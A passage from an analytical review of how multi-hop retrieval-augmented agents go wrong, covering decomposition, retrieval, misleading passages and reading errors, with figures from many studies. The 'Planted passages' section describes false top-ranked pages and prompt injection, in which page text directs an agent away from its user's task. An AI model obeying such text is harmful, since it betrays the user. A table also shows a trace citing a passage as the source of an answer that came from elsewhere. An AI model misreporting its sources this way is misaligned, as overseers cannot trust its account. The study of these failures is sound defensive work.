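They compared this with ChainRAG's rewriting, and with writing all the sub-questions at once and never adding the name. The rest of the system stayed the same. These are the token F1 scores:

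| When the name goes in | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| After the sub-question is written | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| While the sub-question is being written | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

Adding the name during writing was best on two datasets and worst by a small margin on HotpotQA. Lee and Lim attribute the HotpotQA result to its questions mostly having two hops, which leaves less room for improvement. This isn't very convincing, because DER-RAG also planned exactly two sub-questions for 187 of the 200 MuSiQue questions, and never more than two. With only 200 questions per dataset, the small differences on HotpotQA may be noise. When Lee and Lim replaced ChainRAG's rewriting step with their method, F1 rose on all three datasets. On MuSiQue, it rose by 6 or 3 points, depending on how ChainRAG formed its final answer.

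These results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models probably leave out names less often, but neither study measured this.

### Losing the name again when reading

Even when a sub-question is well written, the retrieved text can lack the name. Many systems store and retrieve single sentences, and a sentence taken out of its passage may read "he won an award" without naming the person.

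Lee and Lim illustrate this with a question about the Roud Folk Song Index number of the nursery rhyme that inspired the title *What Are Little Girls Made Of?* ChainRAG identified the rhyme as "What Are Little Boys Made Of?" and put its name in the second sub-question. The search then returned four sentences of the form "It has a Roud Folk Song Index number of", each with a different number. The model couldn't tell which rhyme each sentence was about and chose the wrong number.

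To fix this, DER-RAG puts the main subject of the source passage in front of each sentence before the model reads it. A language model identifies these subjects once, in advance, which cost $1.15 for all 5,927 passages in the three test collections. With the subjects added, DER-RAG picked the right number.

Lee and Lim separated this problem from searching by giving the model the same passages whole, split into sentences, and split into sentences labelled with their subjects. The passages always included the ones that contained the answer. Splitting them into sentences lowered F1 by 2 to 3 points, and adding the subjects recovered most or all of that. The effect on exact match was smaller still, ranging from a loss of half a point on MuSiQue to a gain of 2 points on HotpotQA. Their introduction reports gains of 5 to 9 points in exact match from a similar experiment, but the detailed results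 don't support this. Whole passages did about as well as labelled sentences, so a team with room for the extra text may not need the labels.

A name lost at this stage is also less likely to make the answer off-topic. All four candidates in the nursery-rhyme trace were index numbers, so any of them would have been on-topic.

### Planning ahead or one step at a time

Whether an agent can safely write all its sub-questions in advance depends on the type of question. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025) gives the example "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?" The question names both planets, so the agent can write a sub-question about each at the start and run the searches in parallel. A bridge question doesn't allow this, because the agent can't put Victoria Beckham's name in the second sub-question until it has answered the first.

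DER-RAG therefore sorts questions before splitting them. It writes all the sub-questions at once for comparison questions and one at a time for everything else. A single prompt sorted at least 99% of questions correctly on each dataset. Writing sub-questions one at a time for every question made no real difference on MuSiQue, whose sample had no comparison questions, but lowered performance on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 82 of the 200 questions were comparisons.

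Plans for bridge questions can use placeholders, as PRISMA's do, but the system then has to fill them in. Kang and Li report that in some systems the model leaves the placeholder in the query or replaces it with the wrong name. A plan can also put the steps in the wrong order. On the question about Greyhound buses, LogicRAG searched for the city where "the performer" formed a band before it had identified the performer.

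DeFT-RAG avoids these errors by writing one self-contained sub-question at a time. At each step, the model receives the original question and a short table of the sub-questions answered so far. A smaller model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions, selects the relevant passages and determines when the table contains enough information to answer the original question.

Kang and Li tested DeFT-RAG against 13 alternatives on 1,000 questions from each dataset. On MuSiQue it answered 62.9% correctly with GPT-4o mini, against 57.7% for the next best system, and it had a similar lead with the newer Qwen3.6. On the other two datasets, it beat or roughly matched the best alternative. Some of this advantage comes from selecting passages better. In a smaller test, turning off the selection lowered the MuSiQue score by 2.3 points. Kang and Li didn't test the step-by-step writing separately.

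Their retrieval figures are more direct evidence about planning. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, DeFT-RAG gave the model every passage it needed 46% of the time. Self-Ask, an older method that also writes follow-up questions one at a time, did so 41% of the time, and LogicRAG 19%. These systems differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if advance plans often go wrong at the bridge entities.

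An agent can also reuse the answers to self-contained sub-questions. "In which city is the headquarters of Sazerac Company located?" has the same answer whichever whiskey the original question was about. Across 1,000 MuSiQue questions, DeFT-RAG reused answers from earlier runs for 23% of its sub-questions, with no loss of accuracy.

An agent that writes one step at a time is harder to supervise. A supervisor can check an advance plan for missing conditions before the first search, but a step-by-step agent can drop a condition at any point.

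### Too coarse or too fine

A sub-question is too coarse if it still contains a hop that needs its own search. Kang and Li give the example of a question about when the home city of the maker of Barton Premium Blend whiskey elected its first black mayor. Self-Ask first asked which city the manufacturer has its headquarters in, without identifying the manufacturer. It settled on Bardstown, Kentucky, and never found an answer. DeFT-RAG first identified the Sazerac Company, then New Orleans, and then the decade, the 1970s.

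DeFT-RAG sometimes makes the same mistake, despite its instructions. To compare the ages of two films' directors, it asked for the birth date of the director of *Return to Cabin by the Lake* before identifying the director. On bridge-comparison questions like this one, 38% of such nested sub-questions got no answer, compared with 4% of sub-questions that asked for a single relation.

Splitting too finely is also harmful, because each split is another chance to drop a condition or pursue something irrelevant. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) therefore tries to answer each question before splitting it. If the retrieved passages support an answer, the system leaves the question whole. Otherwise it splits the question into two parts, where the answer to the first supplies what the second needs, and treats each part the same way.

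They express the decision as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the retrieved passages can't answer the question as it stands, *a* the cost of splitting a question that didn't need it, and *b* the cost of failing to split one that did. Splitting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and not splitting has an expected cost of *pb*, so the system should split when

*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *b*)

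In Kim and colleagues' experiments, always splitting lowered exact match by 3.4 points, and a single search without splitting scored 9.7 points lower than Hi-Q. Using these figures as stand-ins for *a* and *b* gives a threshold of about 26%, so the system should split even when it is fairly likely that it doesn't need to. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different test settings and are averages over many questions. Hi-Q splits whenever the model can't find an answer in the passages, without calculating the probability.

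Hi-Q also checks each split before using it. A language model judges whether answering the two parts in order would recover the meaning of the original, with no condition added, left out or moved. If not, the model tries once to repair the split. If the repaired version also fails, the system stops splitting that part of the question. Before the agent runs any searches, a check like this could catch both the Ozzie Newsome plan and the plan that omits the year.

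### When splitting helps a search

Splitting a question doesn't reliably improve the search results. Zhu and colleagues added decomposition without rewriting to a basic search system and tested it on MuSiQue. F1 rose from 29.8 to 37.5 with GPT-4o mini but fell from 37.9 to 30.3 with GLM-4-Plus.

Ammann and colleagues found a modest benefit from splitting alone. On MultiHop-RAG, another set of multi-hop questions, splitting raised the share of questions with at least one needed passage in the top ten results from 78.1% to 81.0%. Adding reranking, in which a slower model compares each retrieved passage with the original question and reorders the results, raised the share to 87.2%. Reranking without splitting left it at 78.1%. One needed passage is rarely enough to answer a multi-hop question, so these figures overstate how often the model had everything it needed.

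Their model also rarely adjusted the number of sub-questions to suit the question. The prompt allowed up to five, and the model wrote exactly five for 98.6% of HotpotQA questions, although about two-thirds of them need only two pieces of evidence. Ammann and colleagues wanted broad coverage, and reranking removed some of the resulting noise. But they warn that splitting can make results worse when the original question is already specific.

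Splitting by condition is riskier than splitting by hop. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies searches for a single document that meets several conditions, such as a page about a gaming laptop that is light, has a certain amount of memory and sells below a certain price. These are not multi-hop questions, because all the conditions describe the same thing. Splitting the query weakens the search, since many laptops meet any one condition but few meet all of them. For queries with four conditions, one search model scored 85.4 out of 100 on ranking quality with the whole query, 82.5 when each piece kept at least two conditions, and 67.6 when each piece had only one.

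The same pieces helped with reranking. After a search with the whole query found 50 candidates, reranking them against smaller groups of conditions improved the ranking by 4 to 8 points over reranking against the whole query, on queries with four or more conditions.

The same reasoning probably applies within a hop. To identify a footballer who played for both Manchester United and Real Madrid and married a singer, an agent should start with one query that contains all three conditions. Separate queries would each match many people, and the agent would still have to work out who appears in all three sets of results. It can check the conditions one by one once it has a few candidates.

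### Checking a decomposition

A person or a language model can make these checks before the first search if the agent plans ahead, or on the sub-questions it asked if it works step by step.

- **Is every condition still there?** Mark each name, date, relation and exclusion in the original question, and find the sub-question that deals with it. "Wife" and "year" should both appear in a plan for the Beckham question.
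- **Can someone answer each sub-question without seeing the others?** Look for pronouns and for descriptions such as "the performer" that stand in for a name. In an advance plan, a placeholder is fine as long as the agent replaces it with the right name before searching.
- **Does the last sub-question ask for the same kind of thing as the original?** If the original asks for a year, the last sub-question should too. For a comparison, apply this check to the final comparing step, which should end in one of the options named in the question, or in yes or no if that is what the question asks.

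## Retrieval: missing passages and passages about the wrong thing

A well-written sub-question can still retrieve nothing useful. Suppose the agent has found that David Beckham's wife is Victoria Beckham and searches for her year of birth. If the results cover only her fashion label and the Spice Girls, the agent has a name but no year. It can search again, report that it found nothing, guess a year, or give the off-topic answer "Victoria Beckham".

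The search can also return a passage about the wrong person. A search for "Beckham wife" might bring up an article about the marriage of Beckham's son Brooklyn to Nicola Peltz. If the agent mistakes Peltz for the wife in the question, it will look up her year of birth and find 1995. That answer is wrong but on-topic, and every later step in the trace looks sound.

Missing passages probably cause off-topic answers more often than passages about the wrong thing do. When a passage is missing, the agent is left with an intermediate answer, which is often the wrong kind of thing. A passage about a similar person usually supplies the right kind of fact about the wrong person. A passage about the wrong thing leads to an off-topic answer mainly when it covers a different kind of thing, such as greyhound dogs instead of Greyhound buses. This is an inference, because researchers have not counted off-topic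 answers separately from other wrong answers.

### Passages that never arrive

Passages for the second hop are easier to find when the ranking takes the first hop into account. *BRIDGERAG* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator?" A ranking based on the question alone puts a passage about the 1984 film above the one the agent needs, which describes Maria Shriver as the wife of Arnold Schwarzenegger. When the ranking also uses a passage about Schwarzenegger, the one about Shriver comes first.

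Bacellar measured the benefit by having a language model rank the same candidates with and without the first-hop passage. Including that passage raised the share of needed passages in the top five from 94.4% to 95.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue the share rose from 80.9% to 81.5%, but that increase could be due to chance. These gains probably understate the value of the first-hop passage, because the system had already used it to write the searches that found the candidates.

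A first-hop passage can also look unimportant. A biography of Schwarzenegger that leaves out his marriage contains nothing resembling the answer, but without it the agent might not know whom to search for next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) argues that standard relevance scores miss such passages because they reflect what a passage contains, not which search it makes possible. Keeping only passages that resemble the answer may therefore discard the ones the agent needs first.

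Sometimes the agent never runs the second search. *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about document collections, reports that 78% of the documents an earlier version missed were second-hop documents. The agent tended to stop once it had material about the first entity, so in the new version a model always checks, after the agent stops, whether the results cover every entity in the chain. If one is missing, the system runs one more search for it.

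A missing passage is weak evidence that the search engine is at fault, because the agent may not have tried a query that would have retrieved it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these passages from those that no query could have retrieved. Both look the same in a trace. Finding a passage once with the same search tools proves that it was reachable, but proving that it was unreachable would require trying every possible query.

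Wei and colleagues used this idea to compare two agents on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Both used GPT-4o mini with the same documents and search tools. One searched freely, while the other kept a list of unanswered sub-questions, aimed each search at one of them, and answered when the list was empty or it reached its search limit. The researchers attributed 382 of the free agent's 551 wrong answers to missing passages, compared with 234 of 533 for the agent with the list. The free agent's share rose from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions.

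The fall from 382 to 234 overstates how much evidence the list recovered. When the second agent marked a sub-question as answered too early, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error, even if a passage was missing. They couldn't apply this rule to the free agent, which had no list. Refusals, which they counted separately, also increased. The total number of wrong answers fell by only 18, so increases in the other categories offset most of the fall from 382.

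The individual traces are better evidence that the agent, rather than the search engine, was sometimes at fault. One four-hop question asks for the date of a feast in the city where a certain music company has its headquarters. The free agent searched for "feast", "city" and "day" before it knew which city, and read general passages about feasts. After 13 rounds, it answered that the date was "not explicitly mentioned". The other agent first identified Universal Music Group and its home city, Santa Monica, then searched for the feast there and correctly answered May 4.

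### Following the wrong lead

Another question from Wei and colleagues asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the gold answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. The free agent searched for the newspaper's name together with "publisher" and "married". One of the top results mentioned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it. The agent read Nell's biography, ran a well-worded search for his wife, and named Nell and Sarah Jane Emery in its answer.

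Wrong leads tend to last because the agent's later searches are about them. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of web-browsing questions about Korea, calls this "candidate capture" and describes how an agent that has committed to a candidate searches only for material about it and treats unchecked conditions as met. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes failures that began with an early wrong candidate and spread through later checks.

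When a needed passage is missing, an agent can follow a wrong lead, because a search engine returns its best matches even when none of them is good. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) describes how this happens in searches over knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The system fills the gap with the top-ranked candidate and bases its next search on it, so the result looks like a complete chain of evidence. Someone reading a trace should therefore check whether each passage is about the right thing, not just whether every step has one.

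Agents can recover from a wrong lead if something contradicts it. One question was when the birthplace of the performer of *Ah Via Musicom* became the capital of Beyoncé Knowles's home state, Texas. The agent with the list first assumed that the birthplace was Houston. It then read that the capital was Austin, dropped Houston, and confirmed that the performer, Eric Johnson, was born in Austin. It correctly answered 1839. The free agent read much of the same evidence but answered 1836.

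The contradiction appeared because the question also required the birthplace to be a state capital. The *North Star* question had no such condition on the publisher's wife. More searches about Nell's marriage would only have confirmed that he was married, so the agent needed to go back and check whether he had published the paper.

### Why long chains are fragile

Trivedi and colleagues' limit of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> for getting all *k* hops right treats the hops as independent, but each search can depend on the answer before it. Liu and colleagues allow for this with the chain rule of probability. If *R*<sub>*i*</sub> means that the agent retrieves what it needs at hop *i*, the probability of success at all *k* hops is

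P(*R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*k*</sub>) = P(*R*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*R*<sub>2</sub> | *R*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*R*<sub>*k*</sub> | *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)

Each factor after the first is the probability of success at one hop given success at all the earlier ones. If every factor equals *r*, the product is again a simple power, *r*<sup>*k*</sup>:

| Success at each hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
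| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

Small improvements per hop therefore matter most on questions with many hops. Raising the per-hop rate from 90% to 95% adds about 9 points on two-hop questions and 16 on four-hop questions.

Multiplying the success rates of two hops gives the success rate of the whole chain if the second rate is measured only on questions where the first hop succeeded. Suppose an agent finds the first passage for 900 of 1,000 questions, and the second passage for 810 of those 900 and none of the other 100. Its success rate at the second hop is 90% when the first hop succeeded, but 81% over all the questions. Multiplying the first hop's 90% by 90% gives 81%, which is the share of questions for which the agent found both passages. Multiplying it by 81% would give 73%, because the first-hop failures would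 be counted twice.

The assumption of equal success at each hop is approximate, but it can fit results fairly well. In the MuSiQue experiment, the agent with the list answered 56.8% of two-hop questions correctly, 50.6% of three-hop questions and 28.9% of four-hop questions. These figures correspond to success rates of about 75%, 80% and 73% per hop. The per-hop rates cover reading and composition as well as retrieval, so the rates for retrieval alone could be higher.

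### Step-by-step search against ideal evidence

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* found that models did better when they searched over several rounds than when they received every needed passage without having to search. The test used 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops, drawn from chemistry preprints, Wikipedia and PubChem, a database of chemical compounds. Astaraki and colleagues chose these questions partly because models could answer relatively few from memory, and because the dataset lists the gold hops.

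They compared eleven models from 2024 and 2025, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. Each model answered the questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model received | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No passages | The question only | 37.2% |
| Ideal evidence | All the gold passages at once, with no irrelevant ones | 69.1% |
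| Step-by-step search | Passages from up to five searches | 80.9% |

In the search condition, a run went as follows:

1. The system searched with the original question and gave the model the top ten passages.
2. The model wrote a partial answer that recorded what it had established so far.
3. It then either gave a final answer or wrote a query for the next missing fact.
4. After each further search, it saw the ten new passages and up to two from each earlier search, and repeated steps 2 and 3.

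Every model did better with search than with ideal evidence. The gain ranged from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 points for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 87.7%.

One possible reason is that a model given all the gold passages at once has to work out which passage belongs to which hop, and a passage for one hop can distract it at another. A model that searches can deal with one hop at a time and write down each result. The searches may also have found useful passages that were not among the gold ones.

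A simpler explanation is that the search condition made the models write more. GPT-4o averaged 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with ideal evidence and 449 with search. Astaraki and colleagues therefore added a control for three of the eleven models. These models received all the gold passages at once, but had to split the question, find evidence for each part and reason step by step before answering.

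| Accuracy (%) | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence with added reasoning | Step-by-step search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

In each case, explicitly reasoning through the question accounted for roughly 80% of the gain from searching. The models still scored 3 or 4 points higher with search than in the control. The amount of writing doesn't fully explain this difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning wrote more in the control and still scored lower. The control can't show whether the difference came from receiving evidence in stages or from finding extra passages. Giving the models the gold passages one at a time would help to separate these explanations.

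An agent's accuracy with gold passages isn't an upper limit on its accuracy with search. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only when it searched, but with search it also got about 11% wrong that it had answered correctly with the gold passages. These results come from a single chemistry dataset, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in other subjects.

### What went wrong in the searches

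The same study used a language model to compare each run with the gold hops and label its faults. A hop counted as missed if no passage from any search mentioned its key entity or relation. A run counted as fixated on a wrong but similar entity if the retrieved passages were mainly about, for example, benzylic compounds when the question required phenoxyl ones. Other labels marked queries that were vague, too broad or aimed at several hops at once.

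| Fault | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed hop | 77.9% | 49.2% |
| Fixation on a similar entity | 84.8% | 30.9% |
| Vague search | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| Overly broad search | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Search covering several hops | 78.3% | 72.3% |

The figures for missed hops and fixation cover only questions that the model had failed to answer from memory. Even so, about half of the runs with a missed hop ended in a correct answer. In one example, the model retrieved passages for the first and third hops but nothing about the molecule that linked them. It still answered correctly, apparently from what it already knew. A missed hop still matters if the agent has to show its sources.

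Missed hops affected 9% of questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for GPT-5, which often stopped after a single search. Fixation affected 11% to 24% of questions, depending on the model (15% to 26% in the study's appendix). It sometimes occurred even when the model had retrieved the right passage. One question indirectly described a class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) and asked which other class influences catalysts alongside it. The first search returned a sentence naming both classes, but the model's later searches focused on phosphines, which belong to the class the question had already described, and it answered "phosphines".

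Off-topic searches, which concern a subject that no hop requires, made up less than 4% of searches for most models and slightly more for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Runs with an off-topic search had an accuracy of 59.2%, the lowest for any type of faulty search.

These differences are associations, and they probably exaggerate the harm each fault does. Models answer harder questions less accurately anyway, and those questions also lead to longer runs, which have more opportunities for faults. For example, an agent might answer 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 40% accuracy. If a harmless fault occurred in 5 of the easy runs and 30 of the hard ones, accuracy would be 47% in runs with the fault and 69% in runs without it.

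This is also a problem for the study's "damage index", which multiplies how often a fault occurs by the difference in accuracy. For fixation, the index ranges from 7 to 13 points per question. The index would equal the accuracy lost to fixation only if fixation caused the whole difference. A better test would restart the same run just before the wrong lead, replace the passage that led to it, and compare the answers.

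### Dropping the entity just found

An agent can also find the right entity and then leave it out of its next search. Astaraki and colleagues checked whether each query kept at least one key name or chemical formula from the previous partial answer. At the second step, 47.2% of GPT-4o's queries kept none. Every model's failure rate peaked at this step and fell at later ones.

Dropping a name like this can be the same missing-name fault that affects sub-questions, but it isn't always a mistake. The first search uses the whole question, so the first partial answer may name something irrelevant. For example, an agent should drop Nicola Peltz if it picked her up from an article about Brooklyn Beckham, but keep Victoria Beckham if it has correctly found her.

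Astaraki and colleagues interpret the peak as largely useful correction, in which models abandon a weak first idea and settle on the right chain. The later fall is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Runs that reach the third or fourth step are a different group from those that stop after two, so the rate could fall even if no model got better at keeping names. To tell correction from forgetting, a reader has to check whether the entity dropped in the trace belonged to one of the gold hops.

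### True passages that don't apply, and false ones that do

A passage can be true and still support a wrong answer. For example, a biography may correctly give David Beckham's birth year as 1975 when the question is about his wife. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares passages like this with false ones. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions specifies a person or thing, a time or a place. One, for example, is about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. Every question includes the option that there is not enough information.

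Each question has three short passages written for it. The gold passage gives the correct answer. The inapplicable passage states a true fact about something else, such as the minimum wage in 2016 when the question depends on the wage in 2015. The false passage claims that the 2016 figure applied in 2015. Because the inapplicable and false passages support the same wrong answer, their effects are easy to compare.

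Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, and measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported:

| Passages the model received | Inapplicable passage | False passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| The gold passage, then the misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
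| The misleading passage, then the gold one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

True but inapplicable passages did little harm when the gold passage was present, which suggests that they are most harmful when the search fails to find it. False passages did harm even alongside the gold passage, especially when they came first. Search results usually list the highest-ranked passage first, so a highly ranked false passage could have a large effect. However, the first passage in this experiment was also placed closest to the question, so either coming first or being close to the question could explain the result.

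Wang and colleagues then asked the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. On a sample of 200 questions, the models recognised inapplicable passages only 62.4% of the time. When they did recognise one, they still gave the wrong answer it supported on 20.3% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. OLMo 2, the model that inapplicable passages misled most often, raised this average considerably, with a rate of 62.3% compared with an average of about 12% for the other five. A model may therefore still rely on a passage when it answers, even if it recognises in a separate check that the passage doesn't apply.

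Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to choose "insufficient information", reduced the harm but made them abstain much more often. When the models had only an inapplicable passage, wrong answers of the kind it supported fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models chose "insufficient information" 77.9% of the time. That is a poor result in a quiz where the model already knows the answer, but an agent that lacks evidence can search again.

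All the misleading answers in MisleadQA were of the right type, so they were on-topic. But in a multi-hop run, the same mistake at an early hop gives the agent a wrong bridge entity to search for next. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It used small models that answered without reasoning first, and each passage made a single claim and stated its subject plainly. Larger models may be misled less often, while the longer and less explicit passages on real websites may be harder to judge.

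Searching can also replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. In the chemistry study, models that searched gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without passages. The figure was 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.1% for Mistral Large. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but misleading passages probably caused others.

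### Planted passages

Some misleading pages are deliberate. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six frontier models in a simulated web where the top search result was a plausible false article. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the models could freely reach truthful sources. They did little extra searching and remained far too confident in their answers. Better sources may not help an agent that accepts the first plausible article, because it has no reason to keep searching.

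Unreliable pages also turn up in ordinary searches. *SafeSearch* (2025) collected 8,933 websites from Google results and looked among them for content farms, which publish low-quality articles to attract search traffic. It also compared an agent's answers to questions about risky medical treatments with and without search. Search often made the agent more willing to endorse the treatments, and a manual review traced many of these changes to unreliable sources such as anecdotal blogs.

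A planted false fact will usually produce an on-topic answer, because it must look plausible as an answer to be useful to whoever planted it. A planted instruction can have a different effect. *SafeSearch* includes tests of prompt injection, in which text on a page tells the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, such as adding particular information to its answer. If the agent follows an instruction that changes its task, the answer may have nothing to do with the original question. The likely sign in the trace is a sudden change of subject, unexplained by the original question, after the agent reads a particular page.

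## Answering the sub-questions: misreading, wrong selection and errors passed on

After a search returns a passage about the right person, the agent still has to derive an intermediate answer from it. Gao and colleagues traced 62% of the off-topic answers they examined to errors in handling sub-questions. Passage errors, where the search missed the relevant passage or no such passage existed, caused 41% of all the answers examined. In the other 21%, the agent planned the next task badly or reasoned badly about a passage.

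Suppose the agent has correctly identified Victoria Beckham and now needs her year of birth. Four things can go wrong at this step:

| Fault | What the passage says | What the agent concludes | Likely final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passage lacks the fact | She launched a fashion label in 2008 | "Victoria Beckham is a fashion designer" | "Victoria Beckham", which is off-topic |
| The agent misreads the fact | She is a year older than her husband, who was born in 1975 | "She was born in 1976" | "1976", which is on-topic but wrong |
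| The agent picks the wrong candidate | She was born in 1974 and married in 1999 | "She was born in 1999" | "1999", which is on-topic but wrong |
| The stated reasoning did not produce the answer | She launched a fashion label in 2008 | "According to the passage, she was born in 1974" | "1974", which is correct |

Only the first fault leaves the agent without a year, so it is the most likely of the four to lead to an off-topic answer here. In the last row, the year probably came from the agent's training, and the trace shows the wrong source for it.

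### Passages that lack the fact

A passage can be relevant to a sub-question without containing the answer. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a sub-question about where Trey Parker was born. The search finds a passage on *South Park* that names him as one of its creators but doesn't mention his birthplace.

To measure how often this happens, they ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, which contain 6,404 hops. The agent retrieved three passages per search. At each hop, a language model judged whether all the passages retrieved so far contained the fact needed for the sub-question, without being given the expected answer. This judge agreed with human labels on 92% of 200 examples. In most disagreements, a person could find the fact and the judge could not, so the judge slightly overstates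 how often facts are missing.

The passages contained the needed fact at 49.1% of hops. Searching them for the answer's text would have given 59.8%, because a name or date can appear in a passage that doesn't contain that fact. For example, "1974" might be the year someone else was born.

Mo and colleagues then checked whether the agent had retrieved the gold passage for each hop:

| Outcome | Share of hops |
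| --- | --- |
| Retrieval failure: the gold passage is missing | 30.7% |
| Extraction failure: the gold passage is there, but the judge can't find the fact in it | 27.3% |
| The gold passage is there and contains the fact | 42.0% |

In this study, "extraction failure" means that the text itself seems to lack the fact. The term is misleading because it suggests that the agent overlooked something.

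The 27.3% figure for extraction failures is probably too high. It counts a gold passage as retrieved if it is among the passages the agent accumulated. A stricter count that considers each hop separately finds 598 extraction failures, or about 9% of hops. The looser count adds about 1,160 hops where the agent supposedly had the gold passage, but the judge found the fact in only 13 of them. Where the stricter count treats the gold passage as retrieved, the judge found the fact in 82% of hops. The most likely explanation is that the looser count includes passages the judge never saw at that hop, perhaps because they arrived later in the run. By the stricter count, extraction failures make up about 18% of the hops where the fact was missing, not the 47% the study reports.

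### What another search can fix

Mo and colleagues also tested two ways of searching again. One rephrased the sub-question and added three more passages. The other retrieved 20 candidates, reranked them and kept the best three. On retrieval failures, adding passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points and reranking raised it by 25.3 points. On extraction failures, accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

An agent that searches again whenever it has difficulty will waste some effort and can also make its answers worse. On three-hop questions, adding passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, presumably because the extra text distracted the model at hops where it already had what it needed. Adding them only where a small trained model predicted that the needed fact was missing raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Across all MuSiQue questions, this selective approach scored 55.6%, against 54.6% for adding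 passages everywhere and 51.9% for adding none, and it needed half as many extra searches as adding them everywhere. On HotpotQA, however, adding passages everywhere scored higher than the selective approach (57.1% against 53.2%).

The −0.5 comes from a fixed collection of passages. For 97.7% of the extraction failures on MuSiQue, Mo and colleagues found no passage in the collection that stated the fact, so no search could have succeeded. On the open web, another page may well give Victoria Beckham's year of birth. If the agent already has a page about her that lacks the year, it should look for a different kind of source, such as a biography, instead of repeating a search that will return the same page. It could also work out the year from another fact, such as her age at her wedding. If neither works, it should record that it found no year, because using something else as the intermediate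 answer leads to an off-topic final answer.

### Misreading and picking the wrong candidate

When the fact is in the passage, current models usually find it, but older ones often didn't. *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long documents, tests models with only the gold pages and with the top three pages from a search. When those three included every gold page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the agent read the page correctly. These mistakes would rarely make an answer off-topic, since the wrong value is usually still of the right kind.

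Estimates of how many wrong answers come from errors in reading rather than searching vary widely. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) tested an agent on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent had read every gold passage in 92% of the cases where its answer did not match the gold answer. On MuSiQue the figure was 37%. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a different retrieval system, reports the opposite pattern, about 33% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53% on MuSiQue. The share evidently depends on the system as well as the questions. Diehl and Lim's agent chose from only ten passages per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it rarely missed a gold passage. Both studies required an exact match, so some of these "errors" are correct answers in different words. Others arose when the agent composed its final answer.

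An agent that seems to have misread a passage may never have opened it. Many search tools return short snippets, and the agent must request the full text separately. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) report that GPT-5 mini, set to minimal reasoning, answered 617 MuSiQue questions without opening any passage and got 22.5% of them right. When the program running the agent rejected its answer until it had opened at least one passage, accuracy rose by 14.9 points. Before blaming the model's reading, it's worth checking the trace to see whether the agent requested the full text.

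An agent that picks the wrong candidate, unlike one that misreads, copies something that is in the passage. In one of Diehl and Lim's traces, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It had read that his mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun, but it answered "Eleanor de Bohun" instead of Mary. The agent used Reflexion, a method in which the model writes feedback on a failed attempt and tries again, yet it gave the same answer in all five attempts. Its feedback was to check Humphrey's family relationships further, although it already had the relevant passages.

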